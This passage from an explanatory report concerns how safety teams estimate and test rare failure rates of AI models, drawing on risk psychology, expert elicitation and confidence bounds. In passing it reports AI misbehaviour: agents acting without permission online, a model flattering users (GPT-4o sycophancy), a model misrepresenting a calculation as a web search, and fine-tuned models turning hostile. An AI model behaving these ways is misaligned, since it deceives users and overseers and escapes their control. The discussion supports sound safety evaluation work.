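Wulff and colleagues had far more data and found that sampling error did not explain the whole gap. They selected cases in which people had drawn an outcome about as often as its true probability implied, such as 9% to 11% of the time for a 10% outcome. Six problems had enough such cases to analyse, and the gap remained in five of them. It also remained in experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error, where it averaged 14.8 points. However, the results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and some of the methods changed the task in other ways, for instance by making people draw 100 times. Attempts to measure directly how much weight people give rare events also disagree. Twelve of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed found that people underweighted rare events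 they had experienced, and fourteen found that people overweighted them.

People may give a rare outcome less weight partly because they rely on what they saw last, which seldom includes it. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half predicted 59%. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only when people decided when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. A team that fixes the size of its test in advance might therefore avoid the problem, although none of these experiments involved software testing.

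Severity matters too, since the failures that worry a safety team most are both rare and extreme. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) had 250 students make repeated choices and see the result each time. When the choice was between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, students took the gamble 79% of the time, even though 40 was the worst loss in the experiment. Another group chose between a certain win of 36 points and a 90% chance of winning 40, where the rare outcome was an ordinary zero. They took the gamble 91% of the time. Mason and colleagues concluded that people give a rare outcome more weight when it is extreme, but still less than they should. Similarly, a safety team might remember one alarming transcript better than its minor failures and still release the model.

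Rarity may not explain the whole gap between described and experienced choices either. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap even when both outcomes of the gamble had a 50% chance. Their students gambled more for gains than for losses after learning from experience, but more for losses than for gains when they read the odds. People may value outcomes differently after experiencing them, so a choice doesn't directly show how likely someone thinks an outcome is.

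Of the two causes, the absence of rare failures from small samples is by far the better established, and it matters more at the rates that concern safety teams. A tester who runs 1,000 prompts on a model that fails once in 100,000 responses will nearly always see no failures, and so will have none to underweight.

### Why surveys show the opposite error

The surveys and the gambling experiments measured different things, so YouGov's respondents could overestimate transgender people's share of the population by a factor of about 35 without contradicting the idea that people neglect rare things. The respondents stated a proportion that nobody had told them and that few had ever tried to count. The students in the experiments made choices, and the researchers inferred from those choices how much weight the students gave each outcome. A student who reads "10%" knows the probability exactly and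 can still choose as if it were higher. When Fox and Hadar asked students to state probabilities, the answers were close to the proportions the students had drawn, but they were off by about six percentage points on average, which is much too coarse to show how people judge a rate of 0.1%.

People also learn about risks from different sources. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A parent who looks up the side effects will read about the seizures. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has only about a 7% chance of having seen one. The doctor can look up the same figure, but long experience suggests that nothing goes wrong.

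Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 runs. An engineer on a safety team who has watched 200 runs has a 98% chance of having seen no harmful action. A colleague on the same team who has just read the UK AI Security Institute's account of agents acting without permission on the live internet knows that such things happen and what they look like, but has learned very little about how often they would happen in ordinary use. The engineer will probably underestimate the rate, and the colleague will probably overestimate it.

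The colleague's error would be an example of availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) demonstrated it with recorded lists of names, each containing 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. After listening, 80 of 99 participants wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names was more numerous. A vivid incident is likewise much easier to recall than the thousands of runs in which nothing happened.

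Just thinking about an event can make it seem more likely. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes research in which people who imagined committing an armed robbery and being arrested for it then judged such events more probable. It also reports that people become more confident in a claim when they encounter it repeatedly, whether or not it is true. An engineer who reads about the same incident in an official report, two news stories and a company chat might therefore come to feel that it has happened several times, though the experiments did not test this.

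Availability can also lower a guess. Someone who has seen only clean runs has no example of the failure to recall, and may conclude that it hardly ever happens. So before relying on a colleague's guess, it helps to know what they have seen and read.

### Percentages, counts and missing denominators

The wording of a rate can affect people's judgement even when the information is identical. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Some read that patients like this one had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, and 21% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one, and 41% refused. This is likely because "20 out of 100" makes people picture violent patients, while "20%" doesn't.

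Counts can also mislead people through denominator neglect, which means focusing on the number of bad cases and too little on the total. In an experiment in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (Yamagishi, 1997), people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice as high.

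People can make the same mistake with test results when models are tested different numbers of times. Suppose model A fails 40 times in 200,000 tests and model B fails 12 times in 20,000. Someone who compares 40 with 12 will think that A is worse, but A's rate is 20 per 100,000 and B's is 60 per 100,000. Stating both rates with the same denominator prevents this mistake.

Neither experiment involved rates nearly this low. The clinicians' result is more relevant to a safety team because the participants were professionals judging harm in their own field. It shows that wording can sway experts too, but not how large the effect would be for a rate of one in 100,000.

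### Listing the ways a system can fail

A question about failure can be general ("How likely is this agent to cause damage?") or can list the kinds of damage. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an account of why the two versions get different answers. They assumed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

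P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler assume that splitting a description into its parts can increase its support but never reduce it, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid. In one of their experiments, students judged the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average answer was 32%, but separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

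Listing the parts raised both estimates but improved only one. Natural causes account for more than 90% of deaths, so 73% was closer to the truth than 58%. Unnatural causes account for less than 10%, so 53% was even further off than 32%.

For example, suppose an engineer gives a support of 2 to "the AI agent causes damage during a coding task" and 98 to "it causes no damage", so the judged probability of damage is 2%. A colleague then suggests splitting damage into deleting files, exposing a password, breaking unrelated code and anything else. If each of these gets a support of 1, the total for damage is 4. The judged probability nearly doubles to 4 / (4 + 98), or 3.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

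If the engineer had never considered exposed passwords, the higher figure from a longer list may be more accurate. But people tend to overestimate small proportions, and over a long list of rare failures those errors add up. An engineer who won't write down any figure below 0.1% will give a total of at least 2% when asked about 20 separate kinds of misbehaviour, however safe the model is. Both effects are predictions for AI teams, because Tversky and Koehler's students were judging causes of death, most of which are much more common than the failures discussed here.

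### One rate in three wordings

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 responses. We could express the same rate as the risk to one user or as the total number of failures per day.

| Wording | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100,000 responses | the rate itself |
| About a 7% chance of at least one failure in a year, for someone who receives 20 responses a day | 20 × 365 = 7,300 responses; 1 − 0.99999^7,300 = 7.0% |
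| 1,000 failures a day, if the model gives 100 million responses a day | 100,000,000 / 100,000 = 1,000 |

The first wording will probably reassure most people and the third will probably alarm them. This is a guess based on the research on counts and denominators, because the experiments described above did not compare these three sentences. A developer could test it by showing each reviewer one wording at random and asking whether the model is safe enough to release.

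The three wordings are consistent but contain different information. The second adds how much one person uses the model, and the third adds total use by everyone. The 7% also assumes that failures don't cluster on particular users. If failures came in groups of five, with each group affecting one user, the 7% would fall to about 1.5%, but the daily total would still be 1,000.

Each wording suits a different purpose. The rate per response is right for comparing two models, the yearly chance is more useful to a person deciding whether to rely on the model, and the daily total is more useful to the staff who deal with the consequences. A figure suited to one purpose can mislead when used for another. Suppose the next model fails only once in 200,000 responses, but traffic grows tenfold to a billion responses a day. The failure rate halves while the daily total rises from 1,000 to 5,000, so the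 developer could truthfully report an improvement and a critic could truthfully report a fivefold increase in failures.

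## Getting better estimates from experts

An expert's estimate of a failure rate depends on how the question is worded, what the expert has recently seen, and what colleagues have already said. Structured elicitation is a family of procedures for limiting these influences. A safety team using one would define the rate precisely, look up the rates of earlier models, ask each expert privately for a range, let the experts discuss their answers, ask again, and combine the results. Ecologists, health economists and nuclear regulators have used these procedures for years, and a few research groups now apply them to AI.

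### Defining the rate and finding a reference class

Experts may disagree about a rate only because they are estimating different things. "How often does the agent delete files it shouldn't?" could refer to steps, sessions or users, and to a test environment or real customers. A better question is "Out of 100,000 coding sessions by paying customers in the first month after release, in how many will the agent delete at least one file that the user did not ask it to delete?" The team can check the wording by asking whether someone with complete logs could work out the answer without further explanation.

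The team then needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one. For a new model, the obvious choice is its predecessors. Williams and colleagues published the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT traffic for four successive models, which gives 27 changes from one model to the next. The median change was a factor of about 1.5, and 19 of the 27 were smaller than a factor of two. Rates rose 14 times and fell 13 times, so a team would have had no reason to assume the next model would be safer.

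These changes suggest a simple starting range, from a quarter of the previous model's rate to four times that rate. Of the 18 changes up to GPT-5.2, 17 fell within this range, as did eight of the nine changes at the next release, GPT-5.4. The exception at GPT-5.4 was extremism, which rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. Extremism was also the earlier exception, which suggests that the rarest failures need a wider range.

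A forecast based only on the previous rate is hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' method of replaying past traffic through the new model was no more accurate overall, although it did better on the failures whose rates changed most. But the previous rate has to be correct. In their registered forecasts, a copying error put the previous rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

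When a new kind of failure has no predecessor, experts have to use other kinds of failure as the reference class. One example is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4's rates for the nine kinds of disallowed content ran from 3.7 to 110.2 per 100,000, so a range based on them would span a factor of about 30. Even that range could be too narrow or too high, because developers track the failures they already worry about, and one that nobody has noticed is probably rarer.

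Asking the model how it would behave is not a good substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares fifteen ways of predicting models' behaviour and reports that the best self-prediction did worse than a forecast made without consulting the model. The experiments measured general behavioural tendencies, not rare failures, but they give no reason to prefer a model's own account to evidence of how similar models have behaved.

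### Asking for a range

An expert whose best guess is 10 failures per 100,000 may believe the rate is between 8 and 12, or may have almost no idea what it is. To find out which, the team asks for quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below the 5% quantile, and a 5% chance that it is above the 95% quantile. Together with the median, these two quantiles describe the expert's prior well enough for most purposes.

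Experts can place very small failure rates more easily on a logarithmic scale, where 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on are equally spaced. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1%, every rate below 1 in 10,000 falls within the first hundredth of the line. The scale should extend well below any rate the team expects, since its lowest mark may otherwise keep experts from giving lower estimates.

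People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and a four-part question can reduce this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. The analyst can then convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 per 100,000, with a range of 4 to 40 per 100,000 and 70% confidence. To get a rough 90% range, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/70 on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 3 to 59 per 100,000.

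Such questions take time to answer. For a single ransomware scenario in that study, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a written reason. A team that asked about 20 kinds of misbehaviour would need 80 numbers from each person in each round, so it may be better to use the full procedure only for failures that could change a release decision.

### Private answers and a second round

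Most structured procedures descend from the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Privacy matters most in the first round. If the head of a safety team says "about one in a million" at the start of a meeting, later answers are likely to cluster around that figure, and the team will mistake one person's opinion for independent agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used Delphi with 272 experts, but setting priorities among risks is a different task from estimating a rate.

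The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its use for AI. Each expert first studies the evidence alone and gives an estimate with written reasons. The organisers collect the answers, summarise them with the median so that outliers count for less, and lead a discussion of the main disagreements. Each expert then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. In Hemming's version, described in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, both estimates are anonymous.

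The experts don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous language, encourage critical thinking and share evidence. In that study, cybersecurity experts looked at the hardest test problem a hypothetical model could solve, then estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. If experts were estimating a failure rate, the discussion might reveal that one engineer was counting responses and another was counting users. They would correct this in the second round, without either having to defer to the other.

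The best-known field test of IDEA is *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Seventy-six people with varying expertise, divided at random into eight groups, estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later compared their answers with what happened. The groups' combined estimates were nearly always better than those of individuals, and estimates improved after the discussion. This is good evidence for asking several people for estimates before and after a discussion, but weaker evidence about estimating failure rates, because reef experts had years of monitoring data and no one was estimating something that happens once in 100,000 cases.

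In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, experts also begin with private estimates, but a facilitator then shows the group everyone's distributions and helps them agree on a single one. This distribution should describe what an impartial observer would reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion. Much of the work is preparation. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, a British guide for health economists, adapts the framework for estimating long-term survival and includes a dossier of evidence, training in probability judgements and a practice exercise.

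A single agreed distribution with reasons attached is convenient for a release decision, but the blog Healthcare Economist points out that certain personalities may dominate the group's discussion and that groupthink can set in. Both problems seem likely when junior engineers discuss a launch with the people who scheduled it. There is also less evidence about the accuracy of agreed distributions than there is for the other protocols, partly because the Sheffield procedure doesn't require any questions with known answers to score the group.

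### Weights from questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model starts with such questions. The experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows and they do not. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst measures how far the observed shares s differ from the expected shares p over N questions:

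D = 2N · Σ s · ln(s / p)

An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least as large as theirs by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

Suppose two engineers answer 20 calibration questions, so that the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | D | Accuracy score |
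|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Engineer B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20.8 | 0.0001 |

Half of the true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only two in 20 should have. To offset this, B's ranges would have to be thousands of times more informative than A's, which is impossible in practice. B's weight is therefore close to zero, regardless of seniority.

Experts like B are common. *Expert Elicitation* reports that in 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Combining experts' judgements helps a great deal. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, compared with a plain average of the experts' medians, pooling their whole distributions and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights.

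The case for performance weights is less clear than these figures suggest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, by Colson and Cooke, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 applications, but that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 on a combined measure of accuracy and informativeness. They were less statistically accurate than equal weights, but scored better overall because they gave much narrower ranges. Specialists such as Burgman and Wintle still describe the merits of performance weights as disputed.

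A developer that measures failure rates in traffic can use those rates as calibration questions. If its engineers guess each rate before seeing the measurement, as suggested earlier, and give a 90% range, the developer can check whether those ranges contain the true rate 90% of the time or 50%. This helps it judge how far to trust their ranges for the next model, even if it weights all the experts equally. It still won't know whether someone who is well calibrated at 50 per 100,000 is also well calibrated at 1 in 10 million, because no measured answers exist for rates that low.

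### Choosing an average

Suppose three experts estimate a failure rate at 1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The combined figure depends heavily on the kind of average.

| Method | Calculation | Combined rate | Failures in 10 million responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1% + 0.01% + 0.001%) / 3 | 0.34% | 33,700 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of (1% × 0.01% × 0.001%) | 0.02% | about 2,150 |
| Median | the middle value | 0.01% | 1,000 |

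The arithmetic mean is right if the team wants the expected number of failures and one of the three experts has the correct rate, with each equally likely to be that expert. The team then faces a one-in-three chance of 100,000 failures, which accounts for most of the expected number however low the other two estimates are. The geometric mean is more sensible if all three experts are making noisy estimates of the same rate and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It treats errors as multiplicative, which suits a quantity that could lie anywhere across several powers of ten.

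Each method can give one expert too much influence. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. Without the 1% estimate, it would fall from 0.34% to 0.0055%, a factor of about 60, while the geometric mean would fall by a factor of about seven. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the most relaxed expert said 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, it would drop from 0.02% to below 0.005%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. The median resists both kinds of extreme answer, but with only three experts it is just the middle expert's estimate.

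Some evidence from forecasts of political events supports averaging on a logarithmic scale. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) got better forecasts by averaging the logarithms of the odds and then moving the result away from 50%. This adjustment was justified because each forecaster knew only part of what the group knew. Most of the events in the study were far more likely than one in 10,000. For a rare failure, the same adjustment would lower an already low estimate, and a safety team should be reluctant to do that without evidence from its own forecasts.

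Averaging ranges can also produce a range that no expert considers likely. Suppose one expert's range is 0.001% to 0.01% and another's is 0.1% to 1%. Taking the geometric means of the lower ends and of the upper ends gives 0.01% to 0.1%, which falls between the two experts' ranges. Pooling the two distributions, with half the weight on each, gives roughly 0.001% to 1%, which correctly shows how uncertain the team is. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging quantiles produced larger prediction errors than pooling distributions, especially with equal weights.

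When experts' estimates differ a thousandfold, the team should also find out why before averaging them. The expert who said 1% may know of a type of request that the others have overlooked. Readers who see only the combined estimate of 0.02% can't tell that the experts disagreed, so the team should publish the individual estimates next to it.

### What debiasing achieves

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. In a standard problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but many people think she probably has it. The correct answer is easier to see with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single group. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the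 other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to improve Bayesian reasoning without instruction*, gave students 15 Bayesian reasoning problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46% when they used natural frequencies. The benefit is usually smaller than that. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 226 results from 35 articles in *Meta-analysis of the effect of natural frequencies on Bayesian reasoning* and found average success rates of 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that many participants converted the counts back into percentages before calculating, which partly explains why most still got the answer wrong.

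Natural frequencies help people use a base rate they already have, but not find one, which is the harder part of estimating a new model's failure rate. An engineer who believes that 10 in 100,000 answers are harmful, when the true figure is 100, will reason correctly from her belief and still get the wrong estimate.

Training in calibration improves people's judgement on the tasks they practise. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer questions in 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module of less than an hour in a four-year forecasting tournament, which improved accuracy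 by 6% to 11%. That is a worthwhile gain for so little training, but it hardly matters when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Neither study trained people on probabilities as low as one in 100,000, and such rare events would provide very little feedback to learn from.

Another remedy is to ask people why they might be wrong. In *Reasons for confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-option questions and then list reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Only listing reasons against it made their confidence more realistic. Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In *When debiasing backfires*, a study of hindsight, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that it had been inevitable, apparently because ten were hard to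 find.

The team could ask each expert for two reasons why the true failure rate might be ten times higher than the expert's estimate and two why it might be ten times lower. Asking only why it might be higher would probably raise the estimates whether or not they were too low, since listing ways to fail makes failure seem more probable. None of the debiasing studies shows how much asking for both kinds of reasons would help with rates as low as those in model releases.

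### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who gives many events a probability of 0.1% is well calibrated if about one in 1,000 of them happens. Checking this takes far more than 1,000 forecasts, because even if the forecaster is well calibrated, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 such events will happen. The table shows how hard it is to tell a good forecaster from a bad one with 1,000 forecasts of 0.1%.

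| True probability of each event | Expected events in 1,000 | Chance of seeing none or one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (forecasts ten times too high) | 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.1% (forecasts correct) | 1 | 74% |
| 0.2% (forecasts half the true value) | 2 | 41% |
| 1% (forecasts ten times too low) | 10 | 0.05% |

If none or one of a thousand forecast events happened, we could rule out that the forecasts were ten times too low, but we would learn little about whether they were too low by half or ten times too high. No safety team makes that many separate forecasts about a release.

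Scoring rules turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty ranks best. For a forecast probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if it happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
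|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.001% | 0.99998 | 0.0000000001 | 11.5 | 0.00001 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. If one event happens in 1,000 trials, a forecaster who always said 0.1% gets a total Brier penalty of 0.9990 and one who always said 0.001% gets 0.99998, a difference of about a tenth of a percent. Their total logarithmic penalties are 7.9 and 11.5. The logarithmic score is therefore much better for rare events. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says a failure is impossible and then sees it happen.

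No scoring rule can make up for a lack of observed failures. Suppose the true probability of failure is 0.1% per trial. There is a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 trials. If that happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets a logarithmic penalty of 1.0 and one who said 0.001% gets a penalty of 0.01, so the less accurate forecaster scores better. A team that judges its experts on a short record without failures will tend to reward the most optimistic.

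The problem is much smaller if experts forecast a rate and the developer then measures it in a large volume of traffic. A rate of 10 per 100,000 produces about 70 failures in 700,000 answers, which is enough to show whether a forecast was only half the true rate. This is another reason to ask experts "How many in 100,000 answers?" rather than "Will it happen?" when the developer can count the failures afterwards.

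### Staff judgement in AI releases

Developers already use their employees' judgement in release decisions, mostly without these precautions. Anthropic listed an "internal model use survey" in its system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it relied mainly on such a survey to rule out one dangerous capability, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. This question is about capability rather than a failure rate, but asking it involves similar difficulties.

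METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains the most detailed published criticism of such a survey. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to the questions. Sixteen employees answered. The lowest option on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

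The procedure may also have pushed the answers down. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only the people with worrying answers can lower the total even if everyone is honest, because nobody checks whether the reassuring answers also came from a misunderstanding.

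METR also doubted that employees can judge such things well. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

Staff judgement can also be right but not acted on. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because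 those users had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and later said that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It also promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good.

The episode shows that testers can notice something that the measurements miss. How often they do so is unknown, because OpenAI didn't report how many sound updates had also felt slightly off. An AI researcher writes in the newsletter Interconnects AI that odd models are common during development and that relying on impressions "feels risky". As an example in natural frequencies, suppose that 5 in every 100 updates have a serious flaw that the tests miss, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Then 4 of the 23 updates that make testers uneasy, or 17%, are flawed. Most alarms in this invented example would be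 false, but an update that made testers uneasy would be more than three times as likely to be flawed as the average update, which could well justify a few days of further tests.

The testers' unease was also hard to weigh because they hadn't expressed it as a number. If each of them had privately written down the chance that OpenAI would have to withdraw the update within a month, the company could have compared their estimates with those for previous updates. After a few dozen launches, it would have known whether its testers' estimates predicted withdrawals.

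### How well researchers predict model behaviour

Few studies have directly tested researchers' forecasts, and the results are discouraging. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 natural language processing researchers pairs of research ideas on topics such as alignment and AI agents, and asked which idea in each pair had worked better in published experiments. Five researchers judged each of the 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. With only 45 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

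Combining opinions didn't help here because there was little knowledge to combine. On average, 75% of the individual answers matched the majority, not much more than the figure of about 69% expected if five people each tossed a coin. The best researcher on each topic was right 60% of the time, but that figure is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked those people after seeing the results. A language model trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance on the full set of test pairs, which suggests that a record of past outcomes helped more than general expertise.

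Researchers have also failed to anticipate an important kind of misbehaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Asking beforehand mattered because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But the researchers rated surprise rather than probability, so we can't tell whether they would have put the chance of such a result at 10% or at 0.1%.

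Both studies concern new research findings, which should be harder to predict than the failure rate of a model that closely resembles its predecessor. Neither collected estimates of a rate. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which developers estimated the rates of rare failures by judgement before a release and then compared their estimates with measured rates.

Such a study would be cheap to run. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan proposed that developers predict test results before running the tests. They would see a first set of results, predict a second set without access to the model, and receive a score. Chan suggested comparing the developers with a control group that knew only basic facts about the model, such as its size. He noted that underestimating a danger may be worse than overestimating it, but that penalizing only underestimates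 would teach people to exaggerate. He also acknowledged that prediction might be so hard for everyone that one could learn little about any particular developer from the scores.

For rare failures, the control group should also have the previous model's rates, because experts' estimates are useful only if they improve on those rates. Before seeing any test results, each engineer would privately estimate the rate per 100,000 answers of every kind of misbehaviour the developer tracks, giving a median and a 90% range. With 20 kinds, a well-calibrated engineer's ranges should contain about 18 of the rates later measured in traffic. An engineer whose ranges contained only 10 would learn from a single release to make them much wider.

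## What zero or a few observed failures show

After writing down its guess, a team runs a test and often finds no failures. This result puts an upper limit on the model's plausible failure rate, though it can't prove that the model never fails. After 1,000 answers without a failure, for example, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.30%. This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the model's future inputs, that the answers are independent, and that the grader labels every answer correctly.

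### The rule of three

The chance that n independent tests all pass, (1 − p)^n, falls as the failure rate p rises. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance reaches 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.299%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

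When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this shortcut, the rule of three, in a 1983 medical article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

| Tests, all clean | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

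Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper bound ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

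A process that sometimes fails can easily produce a record with no failures. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026), language models repeatedly used a software tool that Mao had programmed to fail at one of eight rates. The tool never failed in the main set of trials at the three lowest rates, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%.

The 95% describes the method, which gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The chance that this particular model's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test. For 99% confidence, the shortcut becomes 4.6/n. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and gives an upper limit of 0.37% after 1,000 clean tests, so a team should state which version it used.

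### One failure, and why the usual margin of error fails

If the test contains failures, the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the rate at which a team would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as it did, and its upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than it did. For one failure in 1,000 tests, the two equations are

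1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, so p = 0.0025%

(1 − p)^1000 + 1000p(1 − p)^999 = 0.025, so p = 0.556%

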